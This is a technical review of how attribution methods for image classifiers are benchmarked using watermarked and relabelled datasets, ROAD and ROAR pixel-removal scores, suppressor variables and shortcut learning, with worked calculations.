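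Suppose the region has 100 pixels and the network uses 20 of them equally. The table gives the scores of three attribution maps, each of which spreads its attribution equally over the pixels it highlights.

| Highlighted pixels | Precision (Attr%) | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 that the network uses | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| All 100 in the region | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The 20 that it uses and 20 outside the region | 50% | 20% | 29% |

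The first map is perfectly faithful but falls below Zhang and colleagues' pass mark, while the second gets a perfect score even though the network didn't use 80 of its pixels. Recall made sense for the hand-built network, where every patch pixel mattered, but here it is higher for the less faithful map. Precision is lower for the third map, as it should be, because some of that map's attribution falls outside the region. But precision is the same for the first two maps, and it would also be 100% for a map of 20 pixels in the region that the network never used. A high Attr% is therefore weaker evidence that a map is faithful than a low Attr% is that it is unfaithful.

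Zhou and colleagues ran into the same issue with text. They assigned positive and negative labels to beer reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because a single article is enough to reveal the label, they required an explanation to include at least one article and considered it desirable, but not necessary, to include as many as possible.

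Clark, Wilming and Haufe (*XAI-TRIS*, 2023) likewise note that a model may use only some of the designed pixels, and that an explanation showing only those pixels must count as equally correct. For this reason, one of their scores is a version of Attr%, which does not fall when a map leaves out part of the shape.

Other benchmarks still assume that the network uses the whole shape. For example, Domeniconi and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare each map with the shapes in their answer key, so maps that cover more of the shape score higher. In the example above, the faithful map would get 0.45 and the map of the whole region would get 1. Their networks' high accuracy doesn't justify that difference, because it doesn't show that the networks use the whole shape.

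### When pixels outside the region help

Even the penalty for attribution outside the joint effective region depends on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues say in an appendix that features outside the region absolutely cannot contribute to high performance, but those features may still help the network interpret the ones that predict the label. For example, the surroundings of a dimmed patch can help the network tell that the patch is dimmed.

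Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a minimal case with two inputs in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The label $z$ is 1 or −1. The first input is the label plus some noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. A model that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, but a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly because the noise cancels. The input $x_2$ is called a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that $x_2$ is independent of the label but becomes dependent on it once $x_1$ is given.

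Suppose the label is 1 and the noise is 3, so that $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ an attribution of 4 and $x_2$ an attribution of −3, which sum to the output of 1. If a benchmark counted only $x_1$ as relevant, Attr% would be 4/7, or about 57%. The method would appear to have misplaced almost half of its attribution, even though the model is perfect and the attributions describe it correctly.

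The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In Wilming and colleagues' general version, the two inputs have noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and the weights of the best classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noise in the informative input is strong enough, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large.

Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one with a statistical association with the label, so they regard any importance given to $x_2$ as a mistake. That definition suits a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are related to a disease, but not a test of faithfulness, because the model does use $x_2$ and a score of zero would hide that. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests explanations on images that contain suppressors, and uses the designed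 shape as the ground truth for one of its datasets. A method that learned to leave out suppressors would score higher against such a ground truth but become less faithful.

In a photograph, a translucent watermark can create suppressors. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the mark is white and 20% opaque. Over a grey of 0.5, the mark produces 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A pixel of 0.6 could equally belong to an unmarked, slightly lighter photograph, but if the pixels just outside the mark are 0.5, the network can detect the mark by comparing the two. Clark and colleagues, who used translucent marks on cats and dogs, also expected networks to use some pixels to remove the mark from others. An opaque mark is much less likely to create suppressors, because its pixels are the same whatever lies underneath. Li and colleagues' images have opaque marks, which are white numbers on black rectangles,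 so the contrast is within the mark itself.

The size of the effect in real benchmarks is uncertain. *XAI-TRIS* placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and compared independent noise with smoothed noise, in which the pixels around a shape are correlated with those under it. Sixteen attribution methods mostly scored worse with the smoothed noise, as one would expect if suppressors drew attribution away from the shapes. The drop was clearest for shapes that moved and rotated, but their share in the blended image was also lower (0.375 compared with 0.575), so some of the drop may come from fainter shapes. Where suppressors did cause the drop, the scores don't show whether the attributions were wrong or correctly reflected the networks' use of the background.

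### Checks to run before scoring

Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers insert known shortcut words, verify that the trained model uses them, and only then score attribution methods. The same order makes sense for images, and the verification can consist of three checks.

One check is to measure accuracy with the inserted feature removed. If the new labels still depend partly on the original ones, accuracy well above chance means that the network can manage without the feature, as it could with the dogs and birds. If the labels are completely random, every network should fall to chance, and higher accuracy would suggest a leak in the dataset, such as a trace of the edit outside the region. For randomly labelled datasets, comparing predictions on the same photograph with and without the watermark is more informative. Both versions resemble training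 images, so the prediction should change, and an unfamiliar image would not be the reason. Kim and colleagues could make the same comparison with their boxes and letters.

Another check is to measure the model's accuracy when only the inserted feature is present. Zhou and colleagues advise against blacking out the rest of the picture to do this, because networks may behave unreasonably on such pictures. *AttributionLab* shows how misleading unfamiliar inputs can be. Zhang and colleagues gave their hand-built network extra channels that disturb its output whenever a colour it wasn't designed for appears. They ranked attribution methods with a common test that inserts pixels in order of attribution and tracks the output. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking based on the known correct attributions was 0.42 without the extra channels and 0.02 with them.

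Zhou and colleagues instead define accuracy on the feature alone by treating all images with the same feature as indistinguishable. For a watermark that predicts the label perfectly, this measure always equals the network's ordinary accuracy, so it cannot reveal suppressors. It is more useful to stamp the same mark on many photographs and measure how much the logit varies. If the mark is translucent, one can also keep the pixels inside its region fixed and replace those outside with pixels from another photograph. If the logit changes, the network may be using the surroundings, but the visible seam could also cause the change.

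The last check is to show only part of the feature, for example "IMG" without the digits, or one half of the mark at a time. Recording logits is better than recording accuracy alone, since accuracy can stay the same while the evidence changes, as in the two-picture example. If either half is enough for a correct answer, the network has redundant evidence, and recall has no clear meaning. If only one half works, the network may not be using the other, and a map that leaves it out should not score lower. Partial marks are unfamiliar to the network unless the training data contained some. Adding them to the training data fixes this, but also encourages the network to learn parts of the mark that it could otherwise have ignored.

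## Scoring the same methods on natural, watermarked and synthetic images

Li and colleagues used ROAD to compare natural and edited datasets because Attr% needs a known region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduced ROAD in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to measure how much a network's accuracy depends on the pixels that a map ranks highest.

### How ROAD works

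ROAD takes a trained network, labelled test images and an attribution map for each image. It removes the pixels with the highest attribution, say the top 20%, and fills each gap with an estimate based on the surrounding pixels. The same network then classifies the altered images, and ROAD records its accuracy. ROAD repeats this for larger shares of the image to produce a curve of accuracy against the share removed.

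If the map found the pixels that the network relies on, accuracy should fall quickly, so a lower curve is better. One can also remove the least important pixels first, in which case accuracy should stay high for as long as possible and a higher curve is better.

To fill a gap at row $i$ and column $j$, ROAD takes a weighted average of the eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get twice the weight of the four diagonal ones:

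$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x \;+\; \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

Some of the neighbours may also be missing, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise exact averages. The method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

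An older test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) replaces the removed pixels with one fixed value and then trains a new network on the altered images. The retraining is meant to stop accuracy from falling just because the images look strange, but it also lets the new network learn from the shape of the gaps. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map highlights the object and ROAR removes it. The new network can then infer the answer from the position of the gap, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

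This also happens with real maps. Rong and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white masks showing only which pixels an attribution method had selected. It predicted the CIFAR-10 class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. Li and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by blanking out 70% of each CIFAR-10 image in two ways. Both removed the middle, where the object usually is, but one also removed a small area near the edge whose position depended on the class. The retrained networks reached 66% accuracy without this clue and 88% with it.

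Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels makes the gaps much harder to detect. It also makes retraining largely unnecessary. Rong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the rankings with and without retraining when they removed the most important pixels first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the computing time to less than 1% of ROAR's. Without retraining, ROAD also tests the same network whose maps it is scoring, rather than a retrained one.

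The order in which pixels are removed still affects how methods rank. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between ROAD's two removal orders was 0.58. On Food-101, which has larger photographs of food, it was −0.03, so a method's rank under one order did not predict its rank under the other. Rong and colleagues note that many of the Food-101 curves were very close together, and that the two orders may measure different strengths, such as finding relevant pixels and finding irrelevant ones.

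### Numbers and stripes

Li and colleagues made two edited versions of CIFAR-100, reassigning the labels as Zhou and colleagues had suggested. One has the white number on a black rectangle. For the other, they wrote the label in binary with seven digits, enough for 128 classes. They divided each photograph into seven horizontal regions of equal height, one per digit, and turned a region white if its digit was 1. Class 40 is 0101000 (32 + 8), so two regions are white and the other five still show the photograph.

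The stripes make it hard to define fairly which pixels a map should highlight. Any of the seven regions can turn white for some class, so the joint effective region is the entire image, and scoring against it would give every map an Attr% of 100%. Li and colleagues instead treat only the white regions as modified pixels. But class 41 is 0101001, which differs from class 40 only in the last region. To predict class 40, a network has to use the absence of a white stripe there, and a faithful map that highlighted this region would get a lower Attr%. A low Attr% on the stripes is therefore weak evidence that a method is unfaithful.

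### Two methods built to fit the edits

Li and colleagues built two attribution methods that exploit the design of the edit, to show how much it can influence a score. Both start from an Integrated Gradients map. *Rect* finds the average pixel position, weighted by attribution, and centres a 60-by-60-pixel square there. Pixels in the square score 1 and all others score 0. *Pooling* averages the map within each of the seven horizontal regions and gives every pixel its region's average.

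A small calculation shows why each method suits only one kind of edit. A 60-by-60 square doesn't fit into a 32-by-32 photograph, so the photographs must have been larger versions of the originals. Suppose they were 224 by 224, the size that Li and colleagues used for ImageNet, and that the black rectangle was as big as Rect's square. Suppose also that the Integrated Gradients map was perfect and spread all its attribution evenly over the edited pixels. The Attr% scores would then be:

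| Method | Number watermark | Stripes for class 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rect | 100% | 47% |
| Pooling | At most 27% | 100% |

For class 40, the average position of the two white stripes is in the middle of the unedited region between them. The stripes and the unedited region are each 32 pixels high, so Rect's 60-row square covers all 32 rows of the unedited region but only 28 rows of the stripes, 14 from each. On the number watermark, Pooling spreads the attribution across all 224 columns, but the black rectangle occupies only 60 of them.

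Li and colleagues' measurements followed this pattern, as each method had a high Attr% on the dataset it was built for and did poorly on the other. Li and colleagues also ran ROAD on the numbered photographs and on the original CIFAR-100. Rect ranked first on the numbered photographs at high mask ratios, when ROAD had removed a large share of the picture, but last on the originals.

Rect keeps only one position from the Integrated Gradients map, so it cannot contain more information about the network than that map does. It does well because its author knew what the watermark looked like.

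The ROAD result for Rect needs some caution, however. Rect assigns only two scores, so once ROAD has removed the square, the order of the remaining pixels depends on how the software breaks ties. The square covers about 7% of an image 224 pixels wide, so most of Rect's curve, including the part where it led, would depend on a removal order unrelated to the network.

Rect and Pooling show that a method can rank highly on an edited dataset by matching the shape of the edit. GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP were not designed to detect watermarks, so if one of them matched an edit, it would be by accident. Whether their ranking changes has to be tested separately.

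### GradCAM goes from first to last

For that test, Li and colleagues trained three copies of VGG-16: one on the original CIFAR-100, one on the photographs with numbers, and one on the numbers on a blank canvas. They then applied all three attribution methods to each network and scored the maps with ROAD. The accuracy ranges in the table are approximate and cover all three methods.

| Dataset | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy during removal | Better methods |
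|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 70.4% | 45 to 70% | GradCAM |
| Photographs with numbers | 99.4% | 0 to 25% | Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP |
| Numbers on a blank canvas | 99.9% | 0 to 40% or more | Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP |

Li and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP as "much better than GradCAM" on both sets of numbered images. They do not rank these two methods against each other on any dataset, so the experiment supports only a claim about how GradCAM ranks against them.

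The natural and watermarked datasets share the same photographs, except for the part under the rectangle, and the watermarked and blank-canvas datasets share the same numbers. Adding the numbers changed GradCAM's rank but removing the photographs did not, so the clutter behind a watermark cannot be the main reason for the reversal. Li and colleagues call the results on the two numbered datasets very similar and conclude that the edit replaced the original learning task with a much simpler one.

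On the numbered photographs, accuracy fell from 99.4% to about 25% or less at the smallest shares of pixels removed in the plot, even with GradCAM. This fits a test that removes the most important pixels first, since removing the least important first would have left most of the numbers intact at the start. GradCAM's maps therefore usually led ROAD to remove enough of the number to cause a wrong answer, but less reliably than the other maps did.

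On the original photographs, by contrast, the network's accuracy stayed at about 45% or higher for all three methods, even when ROAD had removed most of the picture. Either none of the methods identified the pixels that the network needed, or removing those pixels did not remove the information in them.

### Does ROAD favour coarse maps?

GradCAM's maps are smooth blobs, while those of Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP are usually grainy. If smooth maps generally score better on ROAD, GradCAM could outscore the other two on photographs without being more faithful.

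There is good evidence for such a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) slightly blurred attribution maps from several methods before running ROAR and ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, which covered three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three proportions of removed pixels. A second way of smoothing, which replaces each value in the map with the highest value nearby, improved the ROAD score in 76.

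They also give a minimal example of how a map can lose information and score better. A picture has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the value of the first pixel. The attribution map is $(2, 1)$ for half of the networks and $(1, 2)$ for the other half, and the test removes the pixel with the higher score. For the second half, the first pixel survives and still gives away the label. Overall, the best possible accuracy after removal is 75%. Now replace each map $(a_1, a_2)$ with

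$$(a_1 + a_2,\; a_1 + a_2 - \varepsilon) = (3,\; 3 - \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The new map is the same for every network, so it is useless as an explanation. But the test now always removes the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%, and the score improves.

Smoothness helps in practice because removing a solid block of a photograph destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues showed this by using ROAR on a dataset of bird photographs. The retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed half of each picture as randomly scattered pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed half as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network being explained.

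Enlarging the CIFAR-100 photographs could make this problem worse. At 224 by 224, each original pixel becomes a patch of about 49 pixels with similar colours. If ROAD removed 80% of them at random, about ten would remain in each patch, and averaging the neighbours would restore most of the picture. Grainy maps aren't random, but they can also leave many pixels in each patch. Integrated Gradients might then identify the right areas and still barely reduce accuracy, while GradCAM removes whole areas that ROAD cannot restore. This would also explain why accuracy stayed so high on the original photographs.

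The way a test fills in removed pixels can determine which kind of map has the advantage. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined Pixel Flipping. Like ROAD, this test removes important pixels first and doesn't retrain the network, but it replaces them with zeros or random noise. Early in the test, removing random pixels lowered the network's output quickly compared with removing pixels chosen by attribution methods. Isolated black or noisy dots make a picture unlike anything in the training data, so scattered removal does a lot of damage. ROAD largely repairs isolated dots, so it favors maps that highlight blocks of pixels.

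It is unknown how much of GradCAM's lead this explains. Song and colleagues counted how often smoothing helped, and acknowledge that the individual differences can be small. A coarse map also doesn't always do well, since Rect's map is a solid square and it came last on the original photographs. Still, Rong and colleagues tested ROAD's consistency only on variants of Integrated Gradients and one other gradient method, all of which score individual pixels. Their results are therefore little help in judging how fairly ROAD compares a grainy map with a smooth one.

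If ROAD also favours smooth maps on watermarked photographs, GradCAM should have had an advantage there, but it lost. A constant bias towards smooth maps therefore can't explain the reversal by itself. It could explain GradCAM's win on natural photographs, but it would make the loss on the watermarked ones more convincing. The bias could have caused that loss too only if ROAD behaves differently on small watermarks.

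### What ROAD does to a number

ROAD treats watermarks differently because its assumption that neighbouring pixels are similar fails at the edge of a white digit on a black background. For example, if white is 1 and black is 0, and ROAD removes a pixel from the middle of a vertical white stroke one pixel wide, the pixels above and below are white and the other six neighbours are black. The estimate is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, so a white pixel becomes dark grey.

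If ROAD removes all the white pixels, every pixel left in the rectangle is black. The averaging equations then give every removed pixel the value 0, so the number disappears apart from the added noise, even if its strokes are thick. If a map ranks the white pixels above all others, ROAD can therefore erase the label by removing a tiny part of the picture. A photograph of a dolphin has no equally small set of pixels whose removal would make the dolphin disappear.

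Fine maps therefore have an advantage on the numbers at small mask ratios. A GradCAM blob over the number also covers black pixels and some of the photograph, so ROAD has to remove more pixels before the whole number is gone. Whether this should count against GradCAM depends on what the map is for. A coarse map is enough to show that the network used a stamp in the corner, but showing which digit it read requires a finer one.

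This advantage should disappear at higher mask ratios. If the rectangle covers about 7% of the picture and a map ranks all of it first, ROAD will erase the rectangle well before it has removed 20% of the picture. Any accuracy well above chance at 20% therefore comes mainly from pictures in which the map ranked some of the rectangle below parts of the photograph. That ranking is a mistake, because the photograph carries little or no information about the new label. So if GradCAM still trailed at 20% and beyond, its coarse maps were also putting attribution in the wrong place.

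Partly erased numbers are harder to interpret. The network might treat a damaged 40 as a 40 or as a 10. Every picture in the watermark network's training set had an intact number, so its response to half a number may depend more on accidents of training than on which half is missing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a hand-built network, unfamiliar pictures made a similar test almost useless for ranking methods, which is a reason to be careful with results from partly erased numbers.

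ROAD can also miss real differences between methods. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) make this argument about pixel-removal tests in general in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and by almost nothing in the third. One method produces the map $(1, 2, 0)$, which matches these differences, and another produces $(2, 1, 0)$. A classifier can tell the classes apart as long as either of the first two pixels remains, so accuracy falls only when both are gone. This happens after two removals for both methods, so the test rates them equally.

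Numbers often have this redundancy, since a few fragments can be enough to identify a digit. The argument applies most directly to tests with retraining, because a new network can learn to use whatever remains, whereas ROAD's fixed network may fail sooner. Even so, similar ROAD curves for Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP would not show that the two methods are equally faithful. Park and colleagues' objection explains how a test can hide a difference between methods, but it does not account for GradCAM's change of position, because that would require the test to reverse a difference.

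### One network for each dataset

Li and colleagues report no seeds, repeated training runs or error bars for this comparison, though they include error bars in another experiment, where they altered attribution maps 1,000 times. The ranking on each dataset appears to come from a single trained network, and the published curves don't show how often another network would give the same order.

ROAD's own randomness is unlikely to matter. When Rong and colleagues ran ROAD five times on CIFAR-10 with the same network, the standard deviation of the accuracy was around 0.1 percentage points or less for the two methods they tabulated. Those runs differed only in the random noise in the filled pixels. Retraining VGG-16 would also change its weights and therefore its attribution maps, but Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure this variation.

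The missing repeats matter more for the result on the original photographs than for the result on the numbered images. Li and colleagues described the gap on the numbered images as large, and it appeared in two separately trained networks, one with photographs behind the numbers and one without, which is a partial replication. GradCAM's lead on the original photographs comes from only one network. If Integrated Gradients came out ahead on those photographs in a second network, the reversal would disappear.

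The comparison also covers only one source of photographs, one network architecture and three attribution methods, and its edited images all have numbers. Li and colleagues also made stripes on photographs and on a blank canvas, but left them out of the three-way comparison. Stripes would have been a useful contrast because they are large enough for a coarse map to cover accurately. If GradCAM also ranked lower on stripes, its lack of detail would be a less likely cause.

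One counterexample refutes the assumption that a ranking on watermarked images always carries over to the original photographs. It cannot show how often rankings fail to carry over, or that GradCAM is more faithful on photographs. The weakest evidence is the original CIFAR-100 result, which has no replication and which ROAD's bias toward smooth maps could affect most.

A fairly small experiment would address both problems by training several networks on CIFAR-100, smoothing the Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP maps until they are as coarse as GradCAM's, and running ROAD again. If GradCAM kept its lead, smoothness would not be the explanation, but if it lost the lead, much of the apparent reversal would come from the score. Song and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of reporting each method's total variation (how much its scores change between neighbouring pixels) alongside its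 result. In their ROAR experiments, a straight-line fit on total variation accounted for 82 to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods.

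## Why editing labels and pixels changes the learning task

The reversal could come from a bias in the score or from what the networks learned. Li and colleagues favour the latter explanation because reading numbers is much easier than recognising objects.

A classifier learns whatever relation between images and labels reduces its errors on the training data. Relabelling the photographs and stamping them both alter that relation, and information theory can be used to measure the changes.

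### How much the photograph still reveals

Take a task with two equally common classes. The label of an unseen image is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the procedure keeps each original label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, someone who knows the original class still has

$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

bits of uncertainty about the new label. The original class therefore carries $1 - H(r)$ bits of information about it. At $r = 0.8$, $H(r)$ is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72, which leaves 0.28 bits. A watermark that appears only on images with a positive new label always carries the full bit, because it reveals the new label whatever the original one was.

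| $r$ | Best accuracy from the original class | Information in the original class | Information in the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.03 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Changing the labels reduces information faster than it reduces accuracy. At $r = 0.8$, a perfect bird expert still gets 80% of the new labels right, but the species carries less than a third as much information about the label as before. The rest of the photograph can't supply the missing information, because the new label depends only on the original class and chance. A network that recognises the species 90% of the time gets even less information about the label, about 0.17 bits.

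This matters for training because classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. In bits, this loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the images, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. On new images, a network that uses only the photograph cannot get its expected loss below $H(r)$, which is 0.72 bits at $r = 0.8$, while a network that detects the watermark can get close to zero.

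The change is larger with more classes. In a dataset of 100 equally common classes, such as CIFAR-100, the label contains about 6.6 bits of information, and the photograph can provide up to that much information about the original label. If the new labels are uniformly random, the photograph provides no information about them, and the stamped number provides all 6.6 bits.

At $r = 1$, we can no longer tell from this argument which feature a network uses, because the object and the watermark are each enough to determine the label.

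### When the labels stay the same

If researchers add a watermark to images without changing their labels, training determines which feature the network relies on. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the larger shape, and was biased towards it even when that shape's colour was the less reliable clue.

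Li and colleagues blackened 5% of each CIFAR-10 training image, about 50 pixels, at a position near the edge that depended on the image's class. They didn't change the labels, and the objects stayed mostly intact because they are usually in the middle. A small ResNet trained on these images classified 32.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88.7% for one trained on ordinary images. Li and colleagues conclude that the network ignored the object and learned the position of the black patch.

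That conclusion is a little too strong. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the network had probably learned something about the objects. Every training image also had a black patch, which the ordinary test images lacked. A network that used both the patch and the object might do badly on those test images because the missing patch disrupts its output.

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and changed a single pixel in each, with a position and colour that depended on the class. They then fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet. Both networks classified new images almost perfectly when the pixel matched the class, but accuracy fell to chance or below when each image had the pixel of another class. These images still contained a diagnostic pixel, so its absence can't explain the errors. The networks had relied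 on one pixel out of 50,176 instead of the object.

They repeated the experiment with faint noise whose average brightness depended on the class. Here the networks did worse on images with no added noise than on images with the wrong class's noise. Removing a feature can therefore lower accuracy by more than the lost information explains. This is a reason not to treat the 32.2% as a direct measure of what the network had learned about objects.

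Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, found a similar effect when they changed the same pixel to the same colour in every image of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on this version of CIFAR-10 classified only 15.56% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. The edit had barely damaged the objects, since a network trained on the unedited images still classified 99.52% of the edited ones correctly. When they applied the pixel edits to other images, the network trained on edited images predicted the pixel's class 72.43% of the time.

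A feature's availability must depend on more than its size, since a single pixel has the smallest possible area. A model probably learns to use the pixel because it looks almost the same in every image of its class, while aeroplanes vary in shape, colour and position.

Networks trained this way can still contain useful information about objects. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) took networks at different stages of training on edited images, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 ordinary images. The best accuracy for the one-pixel dataset was 47.70%, compared with 35.97% for a network with random weights after the same retraining, so training on the edited images had produced some features that help to recognise objects. The original last layer gave these features little weight, so an attribution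 map for the logit should largely leave the object out.

Training doesn't always favour an inserted feature this strongly. When Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every bamboo forest, their network relied only partly on the dog. Relabelling makes the outcome much more predictable by removing the other feature the network could use. It may also make the object harder to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut feature was more available when it correlated more strongly with the label. If the same is true of objects, lowering $r$ makes them less available as well as less predictive.

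### Sharing credit between the bird and the watermark

For values of $r$ between 0.5 and 1, the bird still gives some information about the label, so it is less clear how much attribution the watermark should get. Zhou and colleagues examined this range with 120 networks, using six values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1, five types of edit, and four pairs of species for each combination. The species looked alike in two of the pairs and were easy to tell apart in the other two.

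They derived an expected range from Shapley values. Let $M$ be the pixels that the edit could change, $O$ the other pixels, and $a(F)$ the network's accuracy when only the features $F$ are available. The value of $M$ is the accuracy it adds, averaged over the two orders in which one could add $M$ and $O$:

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

Take a perfect network at $r = 0.8$. With no features its accuracy is 0.5, and with the watermark it is 1, whether or not the bird is available. The bird alone gives at most 0.8. The watermark's value is therefore at least ½ × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35. The total gain to divide is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the watermark's share is at least 0.35/0.5, or 70%. In general, the lower bound for a perfect network is

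$$1.5 - r$$

which falls from 100% at $r = 0.5$ to 50% at $r = 1$. Zhou and colleagues compared Attr% with this bound.

All 120 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, but few attribution methods followed the expected pattern. For watermarks, SHAP's Attr% clearly decreased as $r$ rose. The plain gradient stayed near the predicted range, but only for images that had the watermark. Neither method showed the trend for the other edits. Zhou and colleagues also found no clear difference in the watermark's credit between species that were easy to tell apart and species that were hard to tell apart. They had expected the watermark to get less credit for the easy species, because the network could use the birds more.

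However, the bound isn't a good test of faithfulness when $r$ is above 0.5. Zhou and colleagues treat images with the same original features as indistinguishable, so they calculate $a(O)$ by comparing the network's prediction for one such image with the label of another. A perfect network predicts every label correctly, so its $a(O)$ depends only on the dataset. If the photograph fully reveals the species, two independently relabelled copies of it get the same label with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$. At $r = 0.8$, this probability is 0.68, and the watermark's share is 82%.

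These shares would be the same for a perfectly accurate network that ignored the bird. The formula describes how the dataset divides the information between the watermark and the bird, but a network may rely on them in different proportions. At $r = 1$, the formula gives each half the credit, even if the network uses only one of them, so a faithful Attr% could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leads to counter-intuitive results and leave open whether it is reasonable.

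SHAP's trend on watermarks is encouraging only if the networks relied more on the birds as $r$ rose. Swapping the watermarks, as Malhotra and colleagues did with their pixels, would show whether the networks did so. This uncertainty doesn't arise at $r = 0.5$, because only the edited region can predict the label.

### From many clues to one symbol

In an ordinary photograph, the evidence for a class is often spread out. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) describes networks that score each small patch of a picture separately and average the scores to get the logits. These networks ignore how the patches are arranged, so their success means many ImageNet pictures contain enough local evidence to identify the class.

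The evidence can also be redundant. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for minimal sets of patches that were enough for a network to classify a picture confidently. It found about two sets per picture that had no patch in common, and about five when two sets could share one patch. A network might recognise a dolphin from either its fin or its head alone. When both are visible, removing one may have little effect on the network's prediction.

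Networks rely on different features for different kinds of images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how networks responded, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shapes, contrary to the common view that they favour texture. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Recognising a number stamped on an image does not closely resemble any of these tasks.

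After random relabelling, only the number in the image provides evidence for the label, so erasing it removes everything the network could use. In an original photograph, erasing an animal's fin may leave its head, which can also help identify it. This redundancy is a plausible reason why ROAD lowered accuracy much less on the original photographs than on the numbered ones, though Li and colleagues didn't measure redundancy in CIFAR-100, and ROAD's gap-filling could also be responsible.

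Redundancy can also affect the attribution maps. Suppose a network has one detector for fins and another for heads, with outputs $A_1$ and $A_2$, and computes a logit that stops rising at 1:

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A_1 - A_2)$$

If both detectors output 0.8, their sum is above 1, so a slight change in either leaves the logit at 1. The gradients are therefore zero, and GradCAM gives both detectors zero weight and produces a blank map. Integrated Gradients, applied to the detector outputs with a baseline of zero, does better because the gradient is 1 for the first 62.5% of the path, which gives each detector a credit of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If only the fin is present, the logit is 0.8 and the gradient is 1, so both methods give the fin detector positive credit.

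In this example, GradCAM does better when the task goes from two clues to one, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment it did worse on the simpler task. Real networks are much more complicated, so the example doesn't contradict their result. But it means that knowing a task became simpler is not enough to predict which method will benefit.

### Attribution when the rule is simple or complex

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of complexity directly with their pictures of letters and boxes. Their benchmark, SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework), keeps the same kinds of object and changes the rule that assigns the labels. Two of its seven rules depend on one object, and the other five on several. Under one of the complex rules, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and otherwise the letter does.

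Each map was scored with a version of Attr%, and a score above 50% counted as a success. Each method was judged separately on every combination of objects. For the two simple rules, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. For the five complex rules, only one method succeeded on all such combinations, and it did so for only one rule.

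Average scores dropped more on the complex rules for GradCAM and DeepSHAP than for Integrated Gradients. This suggests that the complexity of what a network computes can affect how much attribution methods differ, at least under this score.

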